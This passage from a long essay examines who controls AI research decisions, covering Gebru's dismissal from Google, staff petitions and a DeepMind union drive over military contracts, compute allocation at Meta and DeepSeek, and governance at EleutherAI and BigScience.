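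Kacholia replied that Google could not meet Gebru's conditions and was accepting her resignation. Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru* reports that Kacholia also said Gebru's employment should end sooner than Gebru had proposed, because parts of the group email were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Google cut off Gebru's account while she was on holiday. In a statement quoted in Business Insider's *One of Google's leading AI researchers says she's been fired in retaliation*, Gebru said, "I hadn't resigned." She had told Google she would respond when she got back.

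The two sides agree on most of the facts. Gebru had said she would leave if Google refused her conditions, and Google refused them. If an employee offers to leave in March unless she gets a raise, and her employer refuses and then ends her job today over an email she sent to colleagues, the employer has decided that she goes today, even though she might well have left in March. Gebru's case looks much the same. Google can reasonably say that she had threatened to resign, but ending her job immediately was effectively a dismissal.

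### What appeal she had

Gebru could appeal to the executives who had given the order, or to Pichai above them. Gebru said her manager, Samy Bengio, was horrified by her treatment, but he did not have the power to stop it. The Hill's *Google CEO says company will review disputed dismissal of top AI researcher* reports that Pichai promised a review, but she had already gone.

Labour law probably offered Gebru little help. Fortune (2020) reported that the US National Labor Relations Board had just accused Google, in a separate case, of using "terminations and intimidation in order to quell workplace activism". But the law that protects American employees who organise does not cover supervisors, and Gebru managed a team. She could have sued, but a court would have ruled on the end of her job, not on whether Google should allow the paper. Nobody independent of Dean's division was responsible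 for hearing her side before the decision took effect.

By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees had signed a letter that called her treatment "unprecedented research censorship". They made up about 2% of Alphabet's workforce, whereas nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter there. Google did not reinstate her.

Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, used automated scripts to search her work messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February, accusing her of copying confidential documents and colleagues' private data out of the company. Most employers would treat that as serious misconduct, but an employee who suspects discrimination has few other ways to collect evidence when the company holds all the records. An independent investigator with access to those records would have given Mitchell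 much less reason to do her own search.

Google announced the results of its review that same day. It would grade executives on diversity goals and hire more human resources staff, according to NDTV, and Dean apologised for how he had handled Gebru's departure. It also promised to improve how it reviewed papers and handled sensitive departures. Google is not known to have given researchers an independent appeal, so the changes did more for the treatment of staff than for control over research. SouthGATV's *How one employee’s exit shook Google and the AI industry* reports that more people left the division in the following months and that Google reshuffled its leadership.

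The paper came out in March 2021 anyway. Google could order its employees to remove their names, but it had no authority over Bender, who had tenure at a university.

### What petitions changed

Google's staff had already used petitions with some success. In 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to help the US Defense Department analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out using AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

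In March 2019 Google appointed eight outsiders to a council that would advise it on AI ethics. More than 2,000 employees demanded the removal of one member, Kay Coles James, the head of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the whole council nine days after announcing it. Formally, little was lost, because the council could only advise. But the episode showed that employees could embarrass Google into reversing a decision without having any say over what replaced it.

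| Protest | Employees who signed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 | Contract lapsed; Google published limits on weapons and surveillance |
| Ethics council, 2019 | More than 2,000 | Google dissolved the council |
| Gebru's departure, 2020 | More than 2,600 | An apology and personnel changes, but no reinstatement |
| Pentagon contract, 2026 | More than 600 | Contract went ahead |

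Google removed the limits on weapons and surveillance from its website in February 2025. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the company agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their bargaining power since 2018. One DeepMind researcher described the staff's leverage as "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough". Staff could do this more easily over Maven, which reportedly brought in only about $9 million at first, than they can now that several rivals have signed similar deals with the Pentagon.

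Private lobbying also failed. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes trying to stop the Pentagon deal from inside the company. He made his case to Dean over lunch, and later messaged the chief executive because nobody else was responding. Senior managers had insisted that Google would not give in, and Dean had signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, which was in court with the Pentagon after refusing such terms. Google signed the deal without evaluating the framework Turner had proposed. This is one participant's account, but it suggests that even Google's most senior researchers had limited influence over whom the company sold to.

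### DeepMind's search for a separate legal form

DeepMind's founders wanted firmer protection than a published principle. When they sold the company to Google in 2014, Google agreed to create an ethics board, and the founders said their technology would not go to the military. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing a person close to the discussions, that the board never met.

According to the same newspaper, DeepMind's leaders told staff in 2017 that they planned to separate from Google and become a "global interest company", a term with no legal meaning. They later pursued a British legal structure, the company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders and is common among charities. Alphabet would have kept funding DeepMind and received an exclusive licence to its technology, but the licence would not have covered uses such as weapons or surveillance. A review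 board of Google executives, DeepMind executives and outsiders would have overseen the arrangement.

Alphabet would have lost a great deal of power under the proposal. An owner can replace a subsidiary's directors at any time, and the new directors can drop any policy. The proposal would have given Alphabet the rights of a customer under a contract instead. If DeepMind had refused to license a model for surveillance, Alphabet could have sued or stopped paying, but could not have appointed new directors to reverse the decision.

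Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told staff in April 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Google never explained its refusal in detail. Money was an obvious reason, since DeepMind had lost about £477 million in 2019 and Alphabet had written off £1.1 billion of its debts. Google would have kept paying for research that was increasingly important to its products while giving up control of it. The founders were also asking for independence after selling the company. Anthropic, by contrast, set up its trust before most of its investors had joined, so they could decline to invest if they disliked the terms.

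In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain to form Google DeepMind. Hassabis took charge of the combined laboratory, and Dean became chief scientist. The merger ended any realistic prospect of separation, but it probably increased Hassabis's real authority, because he now led far more researchers and was responsible for Gemini, the model behind many of Google's products. It also meant that the London staff's work went directly into a product Google could sell to armed forces.

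### The London union drive

In April 2025, two months after Google dropped its limits on using AI for weapons, the Financial Times reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union. A year later, the union's members at DeepMind voted by 98% to ask Google to recognise the union jointly with another, Unite. Google pointed out that only union members had voted, which makes the 98% much weaker evidence of support among all employees.

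The organisers want Google to stop supplying AI to the US and Israeli militaries and to restore its old limits on weapons and surveillance. They also want an independent ethics body and a right for each employee to refuse work on moral grounds. Much of this resembles what DeepMind's founders had tried to negotiate. The right to refuse could give staff collective power. If six of the ten people who understand a system refused to adapt it for a military customer, the project might stall without any vote.

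Google declined to recognise the unions in May 2026 but agreed to talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. If such talks fail, unions can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body that can make an employer recognise them (Reuters, 2026). Staff had not voted by 1 December, but *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported that a ballot of about 1,200 employees was coming soon. The unions need more votes for than against. If 700 people voted, 351 votes in favour would be enough, or 29% of the office, which is why the organisers hope for a high turnout.

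It is less certain what the unions would win. Google argues that they could negotiate over hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts the company accepts. This is largely right if recognition comes by legal order, because British law then covers only pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides agree to more. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) quotes Google describing the request as one about those subjects. The unions would therefore have to bargain for an ethics body or a right of refusal. They would be in a stronger position than petitioners, because Google would have to keep meeting them and they could organise a lawful strike over employment terms. A right to refuse work might count as such a term, but a strike against the Pentagon contract itself would be much harder to defend in court.

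The researchers' scarcity may matter more than the law. Two organisers told Steinhorn, whose newsletter is sympathetic to labour, that managers are very worried about people leaving and have made no layoffs in years. Scarcity also makes leaving tempting, because well-paid researchers can move to a rival more easily than they can organise.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had taken part in the union drive, resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts. In Biddle (2026), *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, she says she stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday. She then criticised Google publicly, although her contract included a lifetime ban on disparaging the company.

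In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce that ban against people who had left, as Breese reports in *‘Nice face of the devil’* (2026). Steinhorn adds that Google is considering amending the contracts that contain the ban. Until it does, former employees depend on a promise that management could withdraw. Liguori's departure therefore won more freedom to speak but did not change the military contracts.

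That same month, Google agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices after a new law gave unions a right of entry, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026). Access helps a union find members but gives it no right to negotiate.

### The case for management

Google has good reasons to keep some of these decisions with managers. Its researchers work with unreleased models and other people's data, so someone has to check papers before they go out. Reviewers may also be franker when the author doesn't know their names. But neither reason required Google to hide the criticisms from Gebru, who was already bound by confidentiality. It could have given her the full text without the reviewers' names, as journals do.

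The need for a single company-wide decision is a stronger argument for managerial control, particularly over contracts. In 2021 Google and Amazon agreed to supply cloud services to Israel under a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus. According to Breese, its terms forbid them to deny service to particular government bodies. If a team at DeepMind could withhold a model from the defence ministry, its refusal might put the whole company in breach. Staff would have to veto a contract before Google signed it, and thousands of people who disagree would have to reach one answer. The 600 or so employees who signed the 2026 letter were about 0.3% of Alphabet's workforce, and nobody knows what the rest thought.

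Executives also have to answer for a lawsuit or a lost customer, while an employee who signs a letter can move to another laboratory. But the executives' accountability is incomplete, because ordinary shareholders cannot outvote Page and Brin, and the people whom a military system might harm have no vote. This weakens the case for excluding staff from discussions, even if managers keep the final say. One researcher suggested to Nolan that employees could have a seat in ethics or deployment reviews, or on Alphabet's board. A seat in the reviews would let staff object before the company commits to a contract, and the process would still produce a single decision.

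### Gebru's institute outside the companies

After her dismissal, Gebru used her interview that December to call for more independent research, so that researchers would have choices besides corporations and DARPA, the US military's research agency. On 2 December 2021, a year to the day after she left Google, she launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with $3.7 million from foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Open Society. Its researchers live in several countries and study, among other things, how AI affects people whom the industry tends to overlook.

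DAIR has no product to protect, so its managers have much less reason to suppress a critical paper. But it depends on foundations, which could decline to renew their grants. If each researcher cost $200,000 a year, the first $3.7 million would pay for six people for about three years. The foundations couldn't order anyone to withdraw a paper, but an institute that expects to need their money again may hesitate to criticise them. Grants of this size also cannot pay for the compute to train a leading model, so DAIR can study such models but not build them.

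DAIR is a nonprofit, not a cooperative, and Gebru runs it as executive director. It is not publicly known to give staff a vote on hiring, dismissals or the budget. Its researchers probably have more freedom than Google's in what they study and publish, but that freedom depends on the institute's purpose and the people in charge. As far as is publicly known, a DAIR researcher who came into conflict with the director would have no clearer formal right of appeal than Gebru had at Google.

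## Meta and DeepSeek: who assigns computing power to researchers

Researchers can have considerable freedom in a company that one person controls, as long as that person allows it. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta (called Facebook until 2021) and holds most of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Liang Wenfeng founded the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek in 2023 and controls it. Both let researchers choose much of their own work at first. Zuckerberg later moved these choices to a small group of executives, while Liang says he still leaves many of them to his researchers. Zuckerberg controlled Meta before and after the change, so ownership alone does not determine how much researchers decide.

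### FAIR's first decade

Facebook set up its research laboratory, FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), in December 2013. According to Meta's history of the laboratory, Zuckerberg went to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to recruit scientists. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University, became FAIR's founding director. He recalled in a 2020 interview, *How Facebook’s Yann LeCun is charting a path to human-level artificial intelligence*, that he had "somewhat of a carte blanche" to organise the laboratory.

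LeCun built the laboratory around open research. By 2020 FAIR was publishing almost all its work and releasing most of its code, including PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models. This helped with hiring, because scientists gain their reputations by influencing other scientists. Many researchers also kept a university post while working at FAIR. In a statement about these joint posts, Facebook (2018) said FAIR's researchers had "the freedom to control their own agenda".

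*Meta's AI research lab is 'dying a slow death,' some insiders say* (Goldman, 2025) quotes a researcher who left in 2021: "you could pitch a project to your manager and just do it". William Falcon, who did part of his doctoral research at FAIR in 2019, compared the work to a professor's, but with much more compute and better pay. Researchers proposed projects and managers rarely refused, but FAIR is not known to have given its staff a vote on the budget or on who ran the laboratory. This was managerial governance with a lot of delegation, which executives could withdraw at any time.

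### The fight over Llama's chips

FAIR's arrangement came under strain when a single project could use the chips that dozens of others might have shared. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, FAIR built Llama, a language model that Meta made freely available in February 2023. Llama put Meta back in competition with OpenAI and Google, but more than half of the Llama paper's 14 authors left within six months. The Information reported that many of them left after a fight over compute with another Meta research team, whose rival model the company eventually abandoned. Two of the researchers later founded the French company Mistral AI.

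Researchers were free to choose their projects, but they had never been entitled to the chips to run them. This mattered little while projects were small. Once two teams wanted the same large block of compute, someone above them had to decide which team got it, and Meta seems to have decided too late to keep many of Llama's authors.

In 2023 Meta also created a product group called GenAI, which took over Llama. Goldman credits FAIR with Llama 2, released that July, while the software industry newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer credits GenAI. In January 2024 Meta combined FAIR and GenAI into one organisation, and a former FAIR leader called the merger a "blow".

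Former employees told Goldman that FAIR received less compute than the generative AI teams. Meta would neither confirm nor deny this, because it does not comment on how it allocates compute. Goldman interviewed seven former employees, and people who have left may be more critical than those who stayed. But their account fits Meta's public shift towards products. LeCun rejected the idea that FAIR was dying. He argued that the product group freed FAIR to concentrate on long-term research, which was a reasonable hope if FAIR kept enough chips for it.

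### Alexandr Wang and the 600 jobs

GenAI released Llama 4 in April 2025 to a lukewarm reception. LeCun later told the Financial Times that the published test results had been misleading, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. GenAI already worked to a product plan, so Llama 4's failure is poor evidence against letting researchers choose their own projects.

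Zuckerberg asked Alexandr Wang for advice. Wang had co-founded Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models. In *A 44-minute call and a memo*, Witman (2026) reports that the two talked by phone for about 44 minutes and that Wang sent a long memo two days later. Wang advised Zuckerberg to rely on a small number of exceptionally good researchers and to be willing to start from scratch. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, and Wang joined Meta to lead what became Meta Superintelligence Labs. FAIR had never claimed to be pursuing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and LeCun doubted that language models would even reach human level.

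In October 2025 Wang announced about 600 job cuts across FAIR and the AI product and infrastructure teams. Virginia Business' *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025) reports that he spared TBD Lab, the newer group building Meta's large language models, and that Meta kept hiring for it. In a memo quoted by Fortune (2025), Wang told staff that with a smaller team, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision".

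The cuts mainly changed whose projects Meta would pursue and how many people could slow a decision down. Saving money cannot have been the main reason. If each job cost Meta $500,000 a year, the cuts saved $300 million, or about 0.4% of the $72.2 billion that the company spent on buildings, chips and other equipment that year. Wang's argument has some force, since a large organisation can spend months negotiating over chips, but executives also learn about flaws in their plans through those negotiations.

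News of LeCun's plan to leave came out in November 2025. By then he was working under Wang, and he told the Financial Times that Wang learned fast but had no research experience. LeCun said that nobody tells "a researcher like me" what to do. According to Ngo (2026), in *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’*, he also said that Wang was not directing his work. He could still choose his topic, but Meta was putting its money and its best-paid recruits into an approach he thought would fail. He is now executive chairman of a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs.

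### Meta in late 2026

A year later, in September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent from Wang's group. In October it released Muse Wonder, the group's first model that Meta calls frontier-class. Meta expected to spend $130–145 billion on capital projects in 2026, nearly double the year before.

Zuckerberg recalled that before committing so much money, he asked Wang, "Alex, you sure this is going to work?" Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, warned Wang several times that a bad model would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Neither Li nor Meta's investors could overrule Zuckerberg, though investors could sell their shares. Zuckerberg's question to Wang suggests that Wang had much of the real authority over the decision, as Aghion and Tirole would expect when a superior depends on a subordinate's knowledge.

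An executive who assigns all the chips still needs people who can use them, and many of Meta's engineers were unhappy with central direction. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) describes a unit of 6,500 people to which Meta had drafted elite engineers to label data, the slow work of marking examples for a model to learn from. Staff called the unit "the gulag", one interrupted a company livestream to insult an executive, and even the chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious". *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Tulloch, a leading researcher, decided to leave but waited until Muse had launched.

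### How Liang described DeepSeek

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, which had stockpiled 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. In DarkWaves' May 2023 interview, *The Madness of High-Flyer*, Liang said the company would concentrate on large models and not rush into applications. He also said in 2023 that for long-term work he cared less about experience than about "basic skills, creativity, and passion" (Fortune, 2025). DeepSeek mostly hired new graduates, while FAIR had recruited established scientists.

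In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang called DeepSeek "entirely bottom-up". He said the company generally did not define roles in advance, and people worked with whoever shared their interest. Anyone with an idea could use the training cluster "anytime without approval", but when an idea showed potential, Liang said, "we do allocate resources top-down".

One of DeepSeek's best-known inventions was developed this way. A young researcher who had been studying attention, the part of a language model that relates the words in a text to one another, thought of a different design. DeepSeek formed a team, which spent months making it work. The new design needed 5–13% of the memory of the usual one. The researcher did not need anyone's permission to start, but the company decided how much to invest once the idea looked promising.

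The first stage of such a process needs little computing power. If 100 researchers each experimented on eight chips from a cluster of 10,000, they would use 8% of it, and the company would still have 9,200 chips for training its next model.

### Growth, money and scarce chips

DeepSeek started with about 150 people, according to KrASIA. By spring 2026 it had around 200, including a research team of more than 100, according to labindex's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026), a summary of a Chinese press report. The research team still had only two levels, Liang and everyone else, and worked in three loosely separated groups for model design, infrastructure and data. Liang attended every team's meetings, and most weekly meetings were open to other teams.

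Liang may find it difficult to keep attending every team's meetings as DeepSeek grows. If a laboratory has ten teams that each meet for an hour a week, its founder can attend every meeting in ten hours. With fifty teams he would need fifty hours, and he would have to skip some meetings or appoint deputies. DeepSeek's flat structure therefore depends on Liang's time as well as his researchers' independence.

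TechNode (2026), citing a Chinese newspaper, reports that at least five core researchers had left DeepSeek since mid-2025. The technical report on DeepSeek's V4 model, published in April 2026, lists nearly 300 contributors and marks only ten of them, about 3%, as having left, but the list would miss anyone who left before contributing to V4. One source of unease was that employees could not tell what their equity was worth, because DeepSeek had no outside valuation, while rivals were listing on the stock market.

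DeepSeek then took outside money for the first time. It raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), including 20 billion from Liang and 10 billion from the technology company Tencent, according to Sinocism (2026). ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) reports that Liang kept full voting control. Neither the new investors nor the researchers therefore got a vote on whether his way of running research continues.

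The most recent account of how DeepSeek works internally comes from a talk Liang gave in May 2026, which leaked in July. Royle (2026), in *Despite China’s 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don’t*, calls it a session with staff, but Sinocism and The Low Down, a newsletter that published a translation, describe a meeting with investors. Liang has not confirmed the recording. In it he says that assigned work should take up no more than half of an employee's time, leaving the rest "unallocated". Employees have no performance targets and generally do not work overtime.

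An investor asked how DeepSeek divides resources between exploratory research and safer projects. Liang replied that exploration needs ideas and very few chips, so "there's nothing to allocate". He also said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, because the company could not afford to buy as much high-quality data as its American rivals.

This evidence suggests that DeepSeek's researchers have kept their freedom over their time as the company has grown. It is much less clear whether they can still use the training cluster without approval. Liang's 2026 answer covers only ideas that take little computing power to test, and chips for larger experiments are scarce. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and Liang said in 2024 that these bans were a bigger problem for him than money. Liang presumably decides which large experiments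 have to wait.

Nearly all of this also comes from Liang, who had a good reason to describe an attractive workplace to investors. Independent interviews with current staff would be far better evidence, and could establish, for example, whether DeepSeek's researchers volunteered to label data or had to. Meta's engineers rebelled over similar work, and DeepSeek's are not known to have done so. That might be because they had a choice, because senior colleagues did the same work alongside them, or because nobody has reported their complaints.

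### Dividing 1,000 processors among ten teams

A hypothetical laboratory has 1,000 processors and ten teams. One team needs 600 processors to train a large model and cannot do it with fewer. Another needs 50 to test an idea that almost everyone else thinks is wrong. The other eight have ordinary projects and want 125 each, though they can make progress with fewer. Together the teams want 1,650 processors, 650 more than the laboratory has.

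**Equal shares** give every team 100 processors. The team with the unpopular idea can run its test and has 50 processors left over. The team with the large model can't train it unless other teams lend it 500 processors. If teams could save their shares, this team would have enough for one month of training after six months, but a rival might have released a better model by then.

A director who believes in the large model gives it 600 processors and splits the remaining 400 among the eight ordinary teams. She agrees with the majority about the unpopular idea and gives it nothing. A director with the opposite opinions would fund the unpopular idea and drop the large model, so the result depends heavily on one person's judgement.

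**A peer vote** could let every team vote on each request and fund the most popular requests first. The eight ordinary teams have enough votes to approve one another's requests, which use up all 1,000 processors and leave none for the large model or the unpopular idea.

| Rule | Large model (needs 600) | Each ordinary team (wants 125) | Unpopular idea (needs 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 100, so it cannot run | 100 | 100, of which it uses 50 |
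| Director who backs the large model | 600 | 50 | 0 |
| Peer vote | 0 | 125 | 0 |
| Same director, with 100 processors open to anyone | 600 | About 44 | 50 |

If the ordinary teams needed the large model for their own work, they might vote to accept 50 processors each so that it could go ahead. The unpopular idea would still lose, because few people believe in it enough to vote for it.

The last row resembles what Liang described in 2024. The laboratory sets aside 100 processors that anyone can use without approval, and the director assigns the other 900. The team with the unpopular idea takes 50 of the open processors, and the ordinary teams share the remaining 50 along with 300 from the director. Each ordinary team gets about six fewer processors than under the director's first plan. But if all ten teams tried to use the open processors at once, each would get only ten, and the test that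 needs 50 could not run as planned. Open access works only if most people use little of the shared supply or someone limits how much each person can take.

### Knowledge against concentration

The best argument for central choice is that some projects are worth nothing unless they are very large. Researchers working separately at Meta could not have committed more than $100 billion to data centres and chips. A director can also stop failing work, which a team that has spent two years on it will rarely propose. Erik Meijer, a former Meta researcher whose team the company laid off in 2022, told Goldman it would be "great if FAIR disappears". He thinks companies should give universities money for fundamental research and keep their own laboratories close to their products.

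But a director can stop failing work only if she can recognise it. LeCun complained that Wang lacked this kind of experience. Liang reads papers, writes code and joins technical discussions, so he is probably better placed to judge an experiment than most chief executives. His example supports choosing a director who understands the research, but it doesn't show how much the director should decide.

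Fama and Jensen point out that delegation draws on knowledge researchers cannot easily pass upward. An AI researcher told Liang's interviewer that in most places, changing the attention mechanism was "an idea that would be shut down at the decision-making stage" because people lacked confidence in it. At DeepSeek the idea did not need approval until there was something to show. Delegation can also duplicate work, as when two teams at Meta built rival language models. This wastes chips if both models work, but it is useful insurance if one might fail.

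A small open allocation alongside central control of large runs seems the best of these arrangements, and Meta could easily supply one. It planned to have about 1.3 million AI chips by the end of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Reorganizes GenAI Team to Accelerate Product Rollouts*. One per cent of them would be 13,000, more than DeepSeek's entire initial stockpile. Such an allocation would need firmer backing than an announcement. OpenAI's Superalignment team was promised a fifth of the company's compute and found that the promise was not enough to secure it.

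We cannot tell from the two companies' results how much it matters who assigns computing power. Between Llama 4 and Muse Wonder, Meta changed its research leadership, hired a new team at enormous expense and nearly doubled its capital spending. Any of these changes might explain why Muse Wonder was better. DeepSeek had a wealthy, technically skilled founder, young staff who had never worked anywhere else, and a chip shortage that forced it to use its hardware efficiently. It might have done as well or better under stricter management.

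Comparing the two companies does not help much either, because they differ in size, country, goals and access to chips. Both are also well known partly because they succeeded, and a laboratory that gave its researchers the same freedom but achieved nothing would get few interviews. A company could learn more by giving randomly chosen teams a small allocation of computing power to use as they liked, then comparing their results after a year or two with those of teams that had to apply for all of theirs. Neither Meta nor DeepSeek is known to have tried this.

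## EleutherAI and BigScience: research communities that built language models

Most early contributors to EleutherAI and BigScience were volunteers, and the two communities trained language models on computing power that companies and the French state supplied for free. At Meta and DeepSeek, by contrast, the company that assigns computing power also pays the researchers who use it.

Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, compared such communities with other projects that let anyone download their models. They interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects. They started from the 250 most downloaded language models on Hugging Face that met a minimum level of reuse, then chose projects from different regions and kinds of organisation. They identified five types of governance.

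| Type of project | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Meta's Llama | The company's staff |
| One research institute | AI Singapore | The institute, under some influence from partners and donors |
| Several organisations led by a research institute | OpenGPT-X, with ten German partners | The partners, under a joint agreement |
| Community with a nonprofit sponsor | EleutherAI | A core group at the nonprofit, with volunteers running some projects |
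| Community with a company sponsor | BigScience | Working groups, though the company may have the final say |

In both kinds of community project, a small core group controlled the critical infrastructure and the most important decisions, while a much larger group helped with the rest. At SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation, the founders decide how to train the Bielik models. Volunteers build tools for collecting data, and the community has supplied more than 60,000 answers to surveys about toxic text.

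The study interviewed only one person from most of the 14 projects, usually someone who helped run the work. A volunteer whose proposal was not adopted might describe the same project differently. The sample also leaves out communities that disbanded before releasing anything popular. One of the four researchers works at Hugging Face, which sponsored BigScience, but the study's finding that the company had the final say in that project is not obviously flattering to it.

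### A chat server and donated chips

EleutherAI started in July 2020 as a server on Discord, a chat platform. Its founders, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao, wanted to build a public copy of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had not released for download. Phang, Bradley and colleagues recall in *EleutherAI* (2022) that most early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields.

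EleutherAI tried to choose its name by vote. According to the group's first-anniversary post, members suggested plenty of names but cast few votes, so Leahy announced that "we've decided" on one of the suggestions.

EleutherAI got its first chips through Leahy, who still had free access to Google's AI processors from an earlier project. On 2 January 2021 the group announced a deal with CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, which would provide the chips to train a model as large as GPT-3. Neither side would pay the other. In return for the chips, EleutherAI would thank CoreWeave prominently, make a version of the model that was easier to run, and publish the result for anyone to use.

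EleutherAI had already planned to publish the model, so the terms suited it. But a global chip shortage delayed CoreWeave's machines for much of 2021, and the volunteers had no other way to train a model of that size. Meanwhile, they used Google's processors to train GPT-J, which had 6 billion parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size. The model they later trained with CoreWeave, GPT-NeoX-20B, had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3.

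CoreWeave also benefited commercially. When EleutherAI announced GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022, people could already use it through a new service that CoreWeave ran with a partner, but they had to wait a week to download it. This benefit was modest compared with CoreWeave's large gift, and there is no sign that CoreWeave told the volunteers what to study.

### How volunteers gained responsibility

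EleutherAI had no formal membership, so there was no defined group of people with a right to vote. Responsibility generally went to whoever did the work. Phang and colleagues describe how a project usually developed:

- A member with an idea ran small experiments, often alone.
- If the results attracted interest, the member recruited other volunteers.
- Once the plan was clear enough, the team could ask for some of EleutherAI's shared computing power.
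- The project might also get its own channel, where anyone on the server could follow the discussion and offer help.

Phang and colleagues report anecdotally that some people with little background in computer science and no research experience became core contributors or project leaders within weeks. They give no count, but the claim is plausible because newcomers could read almost the entire history of a project before joining it, which few laboratories allow.

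People in open-source software often earn authority by contributing. This lets those who know the work make the decisions, and they are also the people who hold real authority in Aghion and Tirole's model. But it also favours people with free time. Someone who can give a project 30 hours a week will usually have far more influence than someone equally knowledgeable who can give it two.

It is less clear who approved the requests for chips. EleutherAI's *Get Involved*, an early guide for volunteers, named four people who were "generally involved with organizing things", including Leahy, Black and Stella Biderman, who later took over the organisation. No public rule defined their powers. The guide also warned that the group had many more beginners than suitable tasks, so a beginner could join quickly but have nothing to do.

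The volunteers started training GPT-NeoX-20B once they had finished their final checks and nobody objected. This was quick, but it did not ensure that the team had thought of everything. In a later retrospective, EleutherAI admitted that the team had forgotten to arrange enough storage for the copies of the model it wanted to keep. The volunteers agreed to move files by hand but forgot more than once, and the run crashed.

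### From volunteers to employees

EleutherAI was mostly inactive for months after it released GPT-NeoX-20B. Leahy and Black had founded Conjecture, an AI safety company. OpenAI hired Gao and Ben Wang, another leading contributor. Stability AI, known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, recruited most of the people who had worked on generating images. As activity moved elsewhere, the remaining members had less reason to stay.

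The retrospective attributes much of this to unpaid work. Leahy and others had found that volunteers would not do boring tasks. Biderman concluded that EleutherAI was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year "and then asking them to do the work for free".

Biderman spent the summer of 2022 "quietly working on a plan" to turn EleutherAI into a nonprofit research institute, with critical support from Stability AI. When EleutherAI announced the institute in early 2023, more than twenty regular contributors were already working full-time. Leahy stepped down as a leader and wrote that he was handing "full control and responsibility" to trusted friends. The community is not known to have voted on the new structure or its leaders.

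Volunteers lost little formal power through this change because they had never had much. The institute could now pay people for dull but necessary work and accept money from companies. Shivanshu Purohit, one of its first leaders, told The NonProfit Times that becoming a nonprofit had allowed it to receive funding from Hugging Face and Stability AI.

### Who decides at the institute

Siviq, a website about nonprofits' finances, reproduces the institute's tax filing for 2024. The filing lists three voting directors: Biderman, who is also the executive director; Colin Raffel, a computer scientist; and Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI. The institute has no members, and nobody outside the board elects directors or approves their decisions. It resembles OpenAI's nonprofit in 2023 in this respect. Under ordinary majority rule, Raffel and Mostaque could together have dismissed Biderman,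 but the volunteers on Discord could not.

EleutherAI's *Staff* page lists only Biderman under leadership. Other staff head the work on interpretability (how models work internally), large-scale computing and policy. The interpretability team has advertised paid jobs for people ranging from part-time doctoral students to senior researchers. EleutherAI does not publish who approves appointments, but presumably Biderman and the team heads approve them.

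Contributions can still lead to authority. Nora Belrose took over a stalled project on reading a model's internal workings, and it grew into a group of projects. She now heads the interpretability team.

Donors could have considerable influence too. The filing shows that the institute raised about $4.8 million in 2023 and 2024, at least 87% of it from donors who gave more than roughly $95,000 each. If one or two of them stopped giving, several people could lose their jobs. The filing doesn't name these donors, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* reports that EleutherAI's backers have included the foundations Open Philanthropy and Omidyar Network, as well as Hugging Face and Stability AI.

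The institute keeps particularly firm control over GPT-NeoX, its software for training models, and the LM Evaluation Harness, its software for testing them. An EleutherAI developer told Linåker and colleagues that dozens of users rely on GPT-NeoX in their working systems and thousands rely on the Evaluation Harness. The developer said that the core team listens to the community, but "we are the decision makers".

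A core team can refuse a change that would mislead thousands of users who would not take part in a contributors' vote. For example, the recommended way to score MMLU, a multiple-choice test, is to see which letter, from A to D, the model gives the highest probability. EleutherAI found that scoring the full text of each answer instead could raise results about as much as moving from a model with 6.7 billion parameters to one with 175 billion. If contributors voted to switch methods, users might mistake the change in scoring for a much better model.

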